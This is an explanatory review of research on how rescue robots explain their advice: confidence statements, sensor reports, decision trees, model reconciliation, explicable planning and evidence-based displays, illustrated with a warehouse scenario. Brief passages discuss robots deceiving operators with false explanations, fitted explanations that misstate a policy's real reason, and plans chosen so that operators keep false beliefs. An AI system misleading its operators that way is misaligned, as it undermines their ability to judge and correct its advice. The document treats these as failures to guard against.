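| Transition | The chance of harm in each state, weighted by the belief in that state | "There is a 5% chance that you will breathe chlorine if you enter without suits." |
| Observation | The latest reading | "My gas sensor has not detected chlorine." |
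| Observation probability | The chance of any reading other than "gas" when gas is present | "My gas sensor will miss chlorine 10% of the time." |
| Reward | The expected reward for each goal separately | "It will be dangerous to enter without suits. The suits will slow you down a little." |

The templates work for any POMDP once someone has written the phrases for the new setting, so a team that moves its robot from chlorine leaks to collapsed buildings doesn't have to redesign the explanations.

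Only the reward sentence mentions both the danger and the delay. But the software chooses its wording by whether the expected reward for each goal is positive or negative, so it would describe both a 1 in 22 chance of exposure and a near certainty as "dangerous". The team leader would learn which two things the robot had weighed, but not that the result was close. A better template for this case would state the comparison: "Suits would add five minutes. The risk of chlorine exposure without them counts as a delay of about seven minutes."

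### The experiment with a faulty robot

Wang and colleagues tested two of the templates, the confidence statement and the sensor observations, in an online simulation of military reconnaissance. They recruited 160 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed results from 140 of them. Only three had any training in reconnaissance or search and rescue.

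Each participant searched three towns of eight buildings each with a simulated robot. The robot scanned each building first, using a chemical sensor, a camera and a microphone, and reported whether it was safe or dangerous. The participant then decided whether to wear protective gear, which took about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off. Participants who entered a dangerous building without the gear died in the simulation, and the team had to search the whole town again.

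Half of the robots were always right. The others had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so they sometimes declared a dangerous building safe, and about one in six of their recommendations was wrong. For each kind of robot, one group received only the recommendation, another also received a statement such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment", and a third received a summary of what the three sensors had detected. The table gives the averages for people who worked with the faulty robot.

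| Faulty robot | Recommendation only | With confidence | With sensor observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions completed | 52% | 97% | 94% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 92% | 87% |
| Compliance | 74% | 85% | 82% |
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Feeling of understanding (1 to 7) | 3.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

Compliance did not differ significantly between the groups, but the other measures were significantly better with either explanation. If one-sixth of the advice in every group was wrong, the formulas for compliance and correct decisions imply that people without explanations accepted roughly 78 per cent of the right advice and 57 per cent of the wrong advice. With confidence statements, they accepted roughly 96 per cent of the right advice and 28 per cent of the wrong advice. The explanations therefore reduced both underreliance and overreliance.

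Confidence statements could do this because the robot's other sensors still worked. When the microphone picked up a hostile conversation and the camera showed nobody, the conflict lowered the robot's confidence in its mistaken assessment of "safe". A participant could learn, for example, to put on the gear whenever the robot's stated confidence fell below about 75 per cent. Participants who were given the sensor observations could notice the same conflict themselves. If a robot had only the faulty camera, or its model overrated the camera, it might report high confidence in its mistakes. Other experiments on confidence statements have had less favourable results.

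With the faultless robot, no measure differed significantly between the three groups. These participants never received a wrong recommendation, so they may have had little reason to read the explanations. They completed 77 per cent of missions without explanations and more than 90 per cent with either kind. Each group had only 21 to 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a real benefit.

The companion paper on POMDP-generated explanations, which analyses data from 202 people, adds a group that received observations from only the chemical sensor and the camera, followed by the two reward sentences. With the faulty robot, this group completed 43 per cent of its missions, no better than people who received no explanation. Participants might suspect that the camera sometimes missed gunmen, but a report that it had seen nobody didn't help them tell whether it had missed one this time.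 Those who also had the microphone's observation could check one sensor against another. The reward sentences did not make up for the missing evidence, though the experiment could not isolate their effect because no other group received them.

The companion paper also shows two weaknesses in the comparison. First, Wang and colleagues ran the groups without explanations in one round and added the two successful kinds of explanation in a second, after seeing that the two-sensor version had failed. Second, all the people with incomplete records came from groups with explanations. The researchers assigned 100 people to the four groups in the second round, and the analysis includes 81. If those who dropped out had been doing badly, the results look better than they should. But even if everyone missing from the groups with the faulty robot had failed every mission, the people given explanations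 would still have completed about 71 per cent of their missions, against 52 per cent for those without.

### Why trust in the faulty robot rose

With either successful explanation, people rated the ability of the faulty robot, which had a broken camera, at about 6.1 out of 7, nearly as high as the faultless robot's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty robot more because the explanations had made it more useful, so the similar ratings may not be the poor calibration they appear to be. In an earlier study by Dzindolet and colleagues, telling people in advance why an automated aid might make mistakes raised their trust by excusing the mistakes, but didn't help them spot any particular one. The POMDP explanations, by contrast, came with each recommendation and helped people judge it.

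The two-sensor group's results support this argument. Its members received plenty of explanation but trusted the robot no more than people who received none. So it seems that reasons raised trust only when they helped participants decide. It is reasonable to rate a robot highly if it is sometimes wrong but gives a usable warning when it is. Participants' decisions measure calibrated trust better than the questionnaire does, because calibrated trust concerns the case at hand and the questionnaire covered the robot in general.

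However, people may also have been rating how well their own missions went. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) reanalysed the 2016 data. Among people who had worked with the same version of the robot and followed its advice equally often, those who had made more correct decisions rated it as more benevolent and as having more integrity. The robot followed a fixed script, so it had not treated these people any better. Each extra correct decision out of 24 was associated with a benevolence rating about 0.13 points higher. At that rate, the five or so extra correct decisions that explanations brought would correspond to a rise of about 0.6 points.

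This could explain part of the nearly two-point rise in trust, though perhaps not all of it. The trust scores in the 2016 experiment were ratings of the robot's ability, and the reanalysis could not show whether success had inflated those ratings too, because only 78 people had answered all the ability questions. In any case, a designer who wants to know whether explanations work should count good decisions before asking people how much they trust the robot.

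### Why a percentage feels like an explanation

People who received only a confidence figure reported understanding the faulty robot's decision-making much better than people who received nothing. Wang and colleagues found this worrying, because "I am 78% confident" doesn't explain how the robot reached its decision. It also doesn't help anyone repair the robot, because it doesn't indicate that the camera is at fault.

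The 2016 questionnaire recorded only whether people felt they understood, so in *Is It My Looks?*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2018) added a test. They recruited 61 students, average age 19, from a US military school for eight missions of 15 buildings each. In every mission the robot was right about 12 buildings and wrong about three, and in half of the missions it gave confidence statements. Afterwards, the students had to name the parts of the robot that needed repair.

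| 2018 experiment | Recommendation only | With confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of understanding (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Score for naming the faulty parts (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Compliance | 89% | 79% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85% |

The confidence figure made students feel that they understood the robot better, but it also made them worse at finding its fault. Wang and colleagues suggest that students who had the figure used it to decide and stopped thinking about where the recommendation came from. Students without it had to learn from the robot's mistakes, so they tried to work out what was wrong with it.

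Another explanation is that when people are asked whether they understand a robot, they consider whether they know what to do. In the 2016 experiment, participants also felt that they understood the faultless robot better than the faulty one, even though both gave the same kinds of explanation. They may have found the faultless robot easier to work with and reported that as understanding. People may also find numbers appealing in themselves. *The Who in Explainable AI* (2021) reports that people with and without a background in AI both had "unwarranted faith in numbers", to different extents and for different reasons.

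At the warehouse, a leader who knows the stakes might be able to decide about the suits from a confidence figure alone. But a leader who also learns that the gas sensor is the weak point can send in a second meter and treat the robot's next ten gas readings with the same suspicion. To make this possible, the robot has to say which sensor its advice depends on.

Explanations lowered compliance among the military students, but among people who worked with the faulty robot in 2016, compliance was, if anything, higher with explanations. Wang and colleagues point out that the students complied 79 per cent of the time, close to the robot's accuracy of 80 per cent, but the rise in correct decisions is better evidence of calibrated trust.

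### Robots that learn what to do

A designer who builds a POMDP has to write down how often the sensor misses gas and how bad exposure is, so software can put these numbers into sentences. Many newer robots instead use reinforcement learning. The robot tries actions, often in simulation, receives rewards or penalties, and gradually learns a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for each state. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2021) explains that the reward may arrive only after many actions. The robot may therefore take a step because of a reward it expects several steps later.

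Some learned policies rest on Q-values. A Q-value estimates the total future reward from taking an action in a given state and then continuing with the policy. It would mean little to a team leader. Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, contrast the explanation "I went left because the Q-value was −0.181" with one that gives left a 73.6 per cent chance of reaching the goal. They propose three ways to obtain such a probability:

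- The robot remembers its training and divides the number of times an action formed part of a successful attempt by the number of times it took that action in that state.
- The robot learns the probability of success alongside the Q-values, which takes less memory.
- Software converts the Q-values into probabilities afterwards with a logarithmic formula.

Counting gives the most direct estimate, and in simulated tasks the other two came close to it. In a user trial, *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2022) found that non-experts rated explanations based on the probability of success above those based on Q-values. They also preferred explanations that compared the action with an alternative. The trial collected ratings, so it doesn't show whether people could use the explanations to reject bad advice.

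A probability of success also has the same weakness as the warehouse percentage. The Q-value for "no suits" would combine the delay and the danger into one expected reward, but a sentence that gives only the chance of reaching the casualty unharmed leaves out the delay, which is half of the trade-off.

Pynadath and Wang's group turned to decision trees, which present a policy as a series of questions. The first might be whether the sensor has detected chemicals, and the answer leads to another question or to an action. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Human-Robot Teams*, Pynadath, Gurney and Wang (2022) applied decision trees to a robot that learned during the mission how much to rely on its sensors. According to Gurney and colleagues, the robot built a tree from its current policy, and the path through the tree for a particular building gave the reason for its recommendation. After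 each update, the differences between the old and new trees described what the robot had learned.

Participants searched 45 locations. One group received no explanation, another received the reason for each decision, and a third also learned how the robot had changed after a mistake, or that it would give the same recommendation for the same readings in future. Only the third group made significantly more correct decisions than either of the others. It also followed the robot's recommendations more often, apparently because its members were more willing to go without protective gear when the robot advised it.

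It is unclear why the decision reasons alone didn't help, since sensor observations had helped in 2016. A learning robot may be harder to judge by its past mistakes, because the participant doesn't know whether it will repeat them. The participant could find this out from the description of what the robot had learned. Just after a robot's advice turns out wrong, a rescue team would find it useful to be warned, "I will give the same advice if I get these readings again."

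More recent methods keep the tree but replace the templates with a language model. In both *Understanding Your Agent* (2023) and *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), software fits a decision tree to the policy's behaviour, finds the path for the current state, and gives that path to a language model, which writes the explanation. The method doesn't need access to the policy's internals, so it can work with almost any robot. The 2025 paper illustrates it with a search-and-rescue task. In the 2023 experiments, people without expertise significantly preferred the resulting explanations to those from baseline methods.

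Tests of how such explanations affect teamwork have lagged behind the methods for producing them. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) notes that systematic evaluation in the standard tasks for human-agent teams is still limited. It derives its explanations from a hierarchical policy, in which one level chooses a subtask and a lower level carries it out. A rescue robot built this way could name the subtask, such as "checking the pump room before the office", as the purpose of its next few movements.

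### When a fitted explanation misstates the policy

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the recommendation. The POMDP templates are faithful in that the software copies their numbers from the calculation, but they can still omit the factor that decided the recommendation. A faithful explanation can also be wrong because the model is wrong. If cold has slowed the gas sensor so that it detects chlorine only half the time, the chance of gas after a negative reading is about 19 per cent, but the robot will still report 4.5 per cent because its model uses the old detection rate.

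A tree fitted afterwards can go wrong in further ways, because the policy did not use the tree to choose its action. The simplest is that the tree and the policy recommend different actions. Developers can measure how often they agree, but a high average may hide disagreement in the cases that matter. Suppose a policy recommends suits only in the 20 out of 1,000 situations that involve a gas leak. A tree that never recommends suits agrees with the policy 98 per cent of the time but is wrong about every leak. Developers should therefore check agreement separately for rare and dangerous situations. During a mission, the robot can compare the tree's action with the policy's before it gives a reason, and withhold the reason if they differ.

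The tree can also match the policy's recommendation but give the wrong reason for it. If chlorine leaks always happened near yellow drums in training, the policy may have learned to recommend suits when the camera shows a yellow drum, while the fitted tree uses the gas reading. The two agree in every training case. At the warehouse, the policy recommends suits because the camera shows a yellow drum of floor cleaner. The team leader is told that the reason is the gas reading, checks that the gas sensor works, and accepts the advice. Comparing actions in the training cases would not expose this error, but a developer could find it by changing one input at a time. If removing the drum from the picture changes the policy's recommendation and changing the gas reading doesn't, the tree's explanation is wrong.

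Even a tree that matches the policy perfectly may describe a pattern without justifying it. For the dock route, an accurate tree would recommend suits after one negative reading and no suits after two. The leader could use it to predict the robot's advice and would know to ask for a second reading. But the tree contains neither the 1 in 22 chance of gas nor the penalty of 150 for exposure, so the leader could not tell whether the robot had weighed the danger sensibly. To let the leader judge that, the designers would have to report both the tree and the rewards they used in training.

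Another approach is to have the robot act on the tree itself. Roth, Liang and Manocha (2021) trained a neural network to steer a robot among moving obstacles, converted the policy into a decision tree, and then analysed and modified the tree to improve the robot's navigation. Topin, Milani and colleagues, in *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, changed the learning problem so that methods that normally produce neural networks would produce a tree. If the robot acts on the tree, the path through it is how the robot reached its recommendation, rather than an approximation of a separate policy. The tree still has to be small enough to read, so it may ignore distinctions that a larger policy would use. If a language model turns the path into prose, the prose must also be checked against the path.

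## Explaining a plan when the robot and the operator know different things

An explanation based on the robot's calculations may not help an operator who has different information about the building. After a collapse, the commander outside usually has a floor plan from before the disaster, while the robot inside has seen which passages rubble has blocked and which walls have fallen. The best route on the robot's map can therefore look like a mistake to the commander.

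Suppose the robot is in the warehouse after an earthquake rather than a gas leak. On the commander's map, a crew would reach the casualty in 4 minutes by the main corridor, 7 by the loading dock and 10 by the roof stair. The robot recommends the dock because it has found fallen racking across the corridor, which the crew would need 12 minutes to clear. It has also found a jammed office door, a dead light in the pump room and a hole in a storeroom wall, but none of these affects the choice of route. The robot only needs to tell the commander, "Fallen racking blocks the corridor," because the commander's map already shows that the dock is faster than the roof stair.

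### Contrastive questions

Without that sentence, the commander would probably ask, "Why the dock and not the corridor?" This is a contrastive question, which asks why the robot chose one option rather than another. The rejected option, here the corridor, is called the foil. A good answer gives a relevant difference between the two, so "The dock is wide enough for a stretcher" doesn't answer the question if the corridor is just as wide.

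*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats such a question as an extra constraint on the planning problem. Here the constraint is that the crew must use the corridor, and the software looks for the best plan that satisfies it. The robot can then answer, "The corridor would take 16 minutes, including 12 to clear fallen racking. The dock takes 7." The robot doesn't have to guess which alternative the commander has in mind, but the commander has to spend time asking.

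If the robot gives its reason along with the recommendation, the commander has not yet named a foil, the alternative plan to compare it with. The robot then has to show that its plan is better than every alternative the commander might be considering, so it needs some idea of what is on the commander's map.

### Model reconciliation

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, objected that earlier planning software explained its plans in a "soliloquy", using only its own model. This suits an engineer debugging the software, but not someone with a different picture of the task. They proposed model reconciliation, in which the software explains a plan by telling the operator the facts that, once added to the operator's own picture, make it the best plan there too.

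A model here consists of the facts at the start, the goal and the available actions, each with a cost, conditions and effects. Unlike a POMDP, it contains no probabilities, so the robot treats its map as certain. Let *M*ᴿ be the robot's model and *M*ᴴ the human's. *C*(π, *M*) is the cost of plan π in model *M*, and *C*\*(*M*) is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. A plan that can't work in a model has infinite cost there. The robot's plan π\* is the cheapest in its own model but not in the human's:

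*C*(π\*, *M*ᴿ) = *C*\*(*M*ᴿ)

*C*(π\*, *M*ᴴ) > *C*\*(*M*ᴴ)

An explanation is a set of changes, *E*, which turns *M*ᴴ into an updated model *M*′. It is complete if the robot's plan is now the cheapest there too:

*C*(π\*, *M*′) = *C*\*(*M*′)

On the commander's map, the route through the dock takes 7 minutes and the fastest route, through the corridor, takes 4. When the robot tells the commander about the racking, the estimated time for the corridor rises to 16 minutes. The explanation is then complete, because the dock is now the fastest route on the commander's map.

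The changes can also concern the robot's abilities. Fetch, a robot with an arm on a wheeled base, must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple. Someone who doesn't know this will think tucking the arm is a wasted step until the robot explains that it can't move with its arm out.

Chakraborti and colleagues require every change to agree with the robot's model, and they point out that the robot could otherwise deceive the operator with explanations it knows are false. As with the POMDP templates, an honest explanation can still be wrong. If the robot has mistaken thick smoke for fallen racking, its explanation makes the commander's map less accurate.

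### How much to tell the operator

Suppose the robot has found two more changes. Debris at the loading dock slows that route from 7 minutes to 11, and the roof stair has collapsed. The dock is still the robot's best route, but the commander is now missing six facts that the robot has. The table shows four ways to choose among them.

| Kind of explanation | What the commander hears | What it guarantees |
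|---|---|---|
| Full model update | All six facts | The two maps agree |
| Plan patch | "Debris slows the dock route to 11 minutes." | Only that the crew can carry out the plan |
| Minimally complete | "Fallen racking blocks the corridor." | The dock looks best on the commander's updated map |
| Minimally monotonic | "Fallen racking blocks the corridor, and the roof stair has collapsed." | The dock still looks best if the commander later learns any of the other facts |

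The plan patch covers only the actions in the plan, so the commander would still prefer the corridor. The minimally complete explanation is the shortest one that makes the dock look best, but a later fact can overturn it. If a firefighter radios that debris has slowed the dock route to 11 minutes, the commander will think the roof stair is now faster, at 10 minutes, and may send the crew to a stair that no longer exists. The minimally monotonic explanation prevents this by including the loss of the stair from the start. It accounts only for facts the robot already has, so a new collapse could still change the best route.

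Both short explanations lead the commander to rank the robot's routes correctly, but they leave the commander believing that the crew will reach the casualty in 7 minutes, when it will take 11. If a second crew could cut through an outside wall in 9 minutes, and the robot's model didn't include that option, the commander would wrongly reject it in favour of the dock. So a rescue robot should give the expected time even when it isn't needed to justify the choice.

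There may also be several explanations of the same length. If racking blocks one end of the corridor and a fallen roof beam blocks the other, either fact is enough to rule out the corridor. The commander would probably rather hear about the beam, because it is a warning that more of the roof may fall. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that people value theoretically equivalent explanations differently.

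### Searching for the explanation

To find a minimally complete explanation, the software starts with the operator's model and changes one fact at a time. After each change, it finds the best plan in the new model and checks whether the robot's plan is equally good. At the warehouse, adding the jammed office door leaves the corridor as the best route, but adding the racking makes the dock best, so the search stops. If no single fact had been enough, the software would have tried pairs. Because it tries smaller sets first, the first set that works gives the shortest explanation. It saves time by starting with facts that affect either the robot's plan or the plan the operator expects.

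To find a minimally monotonic explanation, the software starts with the robot's model and removes facts. It looks for the largest set of facts it can leave out, in whole or in part, without making another plan look better. Leaving out the racking makes the corridor look best, and leaving out the collapsed stair makes the stair look best, so the robot has to mention both but can omit the other four facts. If leaving out a fact makes another plan look better, the software can skip every larger set that contains that fact. Ten differences produce 1,024 possible models, but in four block-stacking problems this rule left only 32 to 128 to examine.

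How much an explanation can be shortened depends on the task. In block-stacking and planetary-rover problems with ten differences, Chakraborti and colleagues found minimally complete explanations of one to three facts. In logistics problems with five differences, the explanations needed four or all five.

The search can also be slow, because the software has to solve a new planning problem for each model it tries. With three differences, it took between 2 and 19 seconds on the four block-stacking problems. With ten, it took between 48 seconds and almost two hours. The researchers also replaced the test for the best plan with quicker checks, such as whether the robot's plan works and whether the operator's expected plan has failed. In two logistics problems, this cut the time by more than half, but it gave three facts where a complete explanation needed five. The search could delay a robot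 that has to plan a long series of interdependent tasks, but not one that is comparing three routes.

### Choosing the plan the operator expects

The robot can choose a plan the operator already expects instead of explaining a surprising one. This is called explicable planning. The plan still has to work in the robot's model, but it may be less efficient than the robot's best plan.

*Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) combined the two approaches. In its demonstration, a Fetch robot has to take a picture inside a damaged building, but the path the commander expects is no longer possible. The robot can clear rubble from another corridor, which requires explaining one change to the map, or take a quicker path through a collapsed wall, which requires explaining three.

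Their method chooses a plan π and an explanation *E* that together minimise

|*E*| + α × (*C*(π, *M*ᴿ) − *C*\*(*M*ᴿ))

where |*E*| is the number of facts in the explanation, and π has to be the best plan in the operator's updated model. The designer sets α, which is how many facts the robot would explain to avoid one unit of extra cost. At the warehouse, clearing the racking and using the corridor takes 16 minutes, 5 more than the dock, but the commander already expects the corridor. It scores 0 + 5α, and the dock, with one fact to explain, scores 1. If α is below 0.2, the robot will choose the corridor and waste five minutes to avoid one sentence.

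The table gives averages from the mock search-and-rescue maps that the researchers used in their study with people.

| Plan | Facts to explain | Cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 |
| Expected by the operator | None | 16 |

The expected plan cost almost three times as much as the best one. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that a robot in a collapsed building might still choose the expected plan if the radio link is too poor for explanations. This is reasonable for the robot's own movements but much less so for advice, because the commander sent the robot in to find out what the map doesn't show. If the robot recommended the corridor because the commander expected it, the crew would discover the racking only when they got there.

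A plan that matches the operator's expectations can also leave them with a false belief. Hanni and Zhang (2021), in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, point out that people revise their expectations as they watch a robot act. If a robot avoids a corridor near a fire, its supervisor may realise that the robot can't tolerate the heat and expect it to avoid other hot passages.

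Hanni and Zhang tested this online with 60 people, who watched a taxi choose which guests to collect. Participants knew that distant guests paid more, and the researchers led them to believe that traffic was light when it was heavy. One group of 20 saw the taxi collect only distant guests, as people would expect in light traffic. This schedule had the worst payoff, −2.4 against 5.2 for the best schedule, and left participants believing that traffic was light. The best schedule produced mixed beliefs. Hanni and Zhang's method, which predicts how each action will change what the observer believes, produced a schedule with a payoff of 4.2 that led people to conclude correctly that traffic was heavy. A commander who watches a robot clear its way down the expected corridor might, like the first group, conclude that the corridor was a good choice.

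### Tests with a mock search-and-rescue robot

The same group then tested model reconciliation on people in two studies, which they report in a second paper called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018). Both studies used 12 maps of a damaged building where rubble blocked some of the paths.

In the first study, students aged 18 to 29 played the robot, and the researchers analysed results from 22 of them. Each saw the true map with a planned route, next to a teammate's outdated map. They had to mark changes on the teammate's map to convince the teammate that the route would work and was the best one. Twelve participants had no other instructions, and most of their explanations gave every difference between the maps. The other ten had to use as little information as they could, and most of their explanations were minimally complete.

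So people didn't naturally keep their explanations short, at least when they had few differences to mark and no time limit. The study is weaker evidence that people think of explanations as map changes, because the researchers had asked for map changes. Participants mostly agreed that the changes were necessary, but they were less sure that they were sufficient, and many added notes of their own. Some compared the route with a particular alternative, and some compared costs. The warehouse commander would need comparisons like these to learn that the dock takes 11 minutes.

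In the second study, 27 people aged 19 to 31 played the commander. They saw an outdated map and the robot's route, and had to judge whether the route was the best one or merely workable. They could ask the robot for an explanation, or pass. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation they requested. The researchers also threatened a 400-point penalty for accepting an impossible route, although no such route existed.

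Most participants who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly. They could also distinguish an explanation that showed a route was the best from a plan patch, which might show only that the route would work. Most agreed that the explanations were helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

Participants did not always ask for an explanation when the theory predicted they would. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues report in the conference version of *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* that when participants' own map showed a better route than the robot's, they failed to ask about 40 per cent of the time, probably because they hadn't noticed the better route. When the robot's route was already the best on their map, they still asked about a third of the time. The researchers attribute this to the threatened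 penalty and the difficulty of finding the best route by eye. Participants also seemed to fall into two groups, one much more cautious than the other. A robot that explains only when its model of the operator predicts surprise would therefore often misjudge who wants an explanation.

These percentages need some caution. The 2018 version gives them for 447 cases, but 27 people with 12 maps each would produce only 324.

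The second study shows that people can use map changes to judge a route. But the robot's reasons were always true, as in the IMPACT experiments, so the study doesn't show how a commander would respond to false ones. The researchers also didn't compare people who received explanations with a group who couldn't ask for any.

### When the robot doesn't know what the operator believes

All of these methods assume that the robot has a model of what the operator believes. Chakraborti and colleagues defend this assumption for search and rescue, where the team starts with a shared map such as the building's blueprint. But a commander also gets information by radio. Suppose someone has wrongly told the warehouse commander that the dock's shutter is down. The robot explains that racking blocks the corridor, and the commander chooses the roof stair. The explanation would have been enough if the commander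 had relied only on the blueprint, but it didn't correct the false report about the shutter.

One solution is to look for an explanation that suits every model in a set of possible operator models. *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (2024) describes 2018 work by Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati that took this approach. "Racking blocks the corridor, and the dock shutter is open" would convince the commander whether or not they had heard the rumour. The message gets longer as the robot allows for more possible beliefs, and it still fails if the commander holds a belief outside the set.

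The operator's question can narrow down what the operator might believe. A commander who asks "Why not the corridor?" probably believes that it is open. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati developed a way, also in 2018, to estimate the operator's model from the foil, which is the alternative the operator asks about.

A robot can also learn what the operator believes through conversation. In *On Model Reconciliation* (2022), the robot doesn't know the human's model, so it proposes an explanation, the human evaluates it, and the robot uses the reply to make a better proposal. The method assumes that both describe the task in the same terms, that both are truthful and that communication is perfect. Communication is unlikely to be perfect in a collapsed building, and each extra round takes some of the operator's time.

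In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) replaced the formal model of the human with a language model. They built the system for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that helps people with severe motor impairments. When the user asks why the robot can't do something, the language model identifies the object and action in the question and looks for them in the robot's records. The search may show that the robot doesn't recognise that kind of object, hasn't seen it in the room, has never learned the action, or has recorded a condition for the action as unmet. It may also show that the robot can do the task after all.

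The user can then correct the robot. If the robot says it can't use the microwave because the door is closed, and the user replies that the door is open, the system changes the robot's record. The earlier methods only corrected the human, although the robot may be wrong. A rescue robot would also need to accept corrections, since the crew may have cleared the racking after the robot passed. But it shouldn't automatically overwrite its observation, because the person on the radio may have an older report. A safer design would show the commander both claims with their times and suggest checking again.

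A robot could also ask a language model how the operator would react to a plan. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested this with 20 written situations, some of them in search and rescue. GPT-4 judged whether an observer would find the robot's behaviour understandable or predictable, and its answers were close to those of 100 online participants. When the researchers added that the observer couldn't see the robot, the right answer became "can't say", and GPT-4 gave it in only one of the 20 situations. In a separate test with a blurred video of a real robot, 15 of 20 people answered correctly. GPT-4 is now an old model and newer ones may do better, but the test is useful because a robot that relies on a model of the commander has to detect when the commander's video feed has failed.

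Some researchers also question whether the robot should have to show that its plan is the best. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) covers plans that combine separate actions with continuously changing quantities, such as when a crew moves through a building while gas spreads. No algorithm can find the best plan for every such problem, so a robot often couldn't truthfully claim that its plan is the best. It could still show that the dock is faster than the corridor, which is what the commander asked.

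Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, judge route explanations by how well a listener could act on them. A language model turns each explanation into guidance for a simulated traveller who can't see the whole map. The explanation scores well if the traveller arrives efficiently and reliably, and loses points if the traveller has to replan on the way. The researchers collected 1,200 explanations for 24 maps and tested how people navigated with better and worse ones. These explanations gave directions rather than reasons for choosing a route, but a rescue robot could use the same method to compare possible messages before sending one. In the warehouse, it could simulate a commander who hears only about the racking and then learns of the debris at the dock. The simulated crew would go to the collapsed stair, so the robot would add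 the stair to its message.

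## Recommending an action or showing the evidence

Once a robot has compared the routes into a building, it can recommend the best one, rank them all, or present its findings and let the operator choose. The table shows how the warehouse message might read in each design.

| Design | What the team leader receives |
|---|---|
| Single recommendation | "Put on chemical suits and enter by the loading dock." |
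| Ranked options | "1. Dock, in suits. 2. Corridor, in suits. 3. Corridor, without suits." |
| Evidence for and against | "Dock, in suits. For: no chlorine measured. Against: nine minutes to the casualty, floor-level air not measured. Corridor, without suits. For: four minutes. Against: chlorine halfway along, measured six minutes ago." |

With a ranked list, the leader already knows what to try next if the dock turns out to be blocked. But the list doesn't show whether the first option is far better than the second or only slightly better. A leader in a hurry may also read only the top line, and so treat the list as a single recommendation. The two-plan IMPACT displays were short lists of this kind.

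### The argument for leaving the choice open

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that software should often provide evidence instead of recommendations, an approach he calls evaluative AI. The software narrows the options to a plausible few, and the person picks one to examine. The software then gives the evidence for and against that option, and the person can examine another.

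He starts from the problem that people tend either to ignore recommendations or to follow them blindly. Designers added explanations to solve this, but many people pay little attention to the explanations. An explanation of a recommendation is also one-sided. If the team leader asks why the robot prefers the dock to the corridor, the answer covers the corridor's drawbacks but not its advantages.

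Miller also thinks evidence suits the way experts reason. Gary Klein, who had studied the fire commanders, later found that people first use intuition to reach a few likely options and then look for evidence about each. Miller cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, in which the best decisions came from those who quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better.

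Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights three of seven possible diagnoses without ranking them, because he expects people would fixate on the top-ranked one. A doctor who selects a diagnosis sees which features of the lesion support it and which count against it.

A rescue robot would need a different rule for narrowing the options, one that considers how bad each possibility is as well as how likely it is. Dropping unlikely diagnoses makes sense when the question is what is wrong with the patient. But the warehouse crew needed suits because of a 1 in 22 chance of chlorine, and a filter that removed unlikely possibilities would have removed chlorine.

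### Whether there is time to weigh evidence

Miller limits his proposal to infrequent decisions with serious consequences, where the person has time to explore. He doubts that it would reduce mental effort and concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice* (2025), a clinical case study, warns that evaluative AI takes more effort and that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation.

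Two experiments from 2024 give conflicting results. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people used software to help them judge whether house prices were low, medium or high. Those who received evidence about each possibility were more accurate than those who received recommendations. They followed wrong advice less often, though they rejected correct advice slightly more often, and they took no longer to decide.

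Kornowicz (2024) found no such benefit in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*. He asked 375 people in Germany, not chosen for expertise, to estimate the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. They saw 20 facts about each stranger, such as age and education. The table shows the average squared difference between the estimate and the truth, so lower is better. Answering 50 per cent every time would score 0.25.

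| Help from the software | Average error | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in error were not statistically significant, but every group with evidence took significantly longer than the group with only a recommendation. The extra 11 to 16 seconds would matter to a team leader with a minute to decide. In the group that had to request evidence, which was closest to Miller's design, only 63 per cent of people opened both sides for all four strangers.

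Evidence had little chance of helping in the experiment because the software was hardly better at the task than the participants, who saw the same 20 facts that it used. A team leader may know something the robot doesn't, and neither experiment tested whether evidence helps people use that knowledge.

A shorter exchange might suit an emergency better. The leader says, "I'm sending them down the corridor," and the robot replies, "Chlorine halfway along, measured six minutes ago." The reply takes no longer than a recommendation, and it gives the leader evidence against a first idea, which is what Rudolph's best trainees looked for. But this only works if the leader states the plan, so the robot would still have to volunteer a warning when the leader doesn't.

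### Drawing the move or the map behind it

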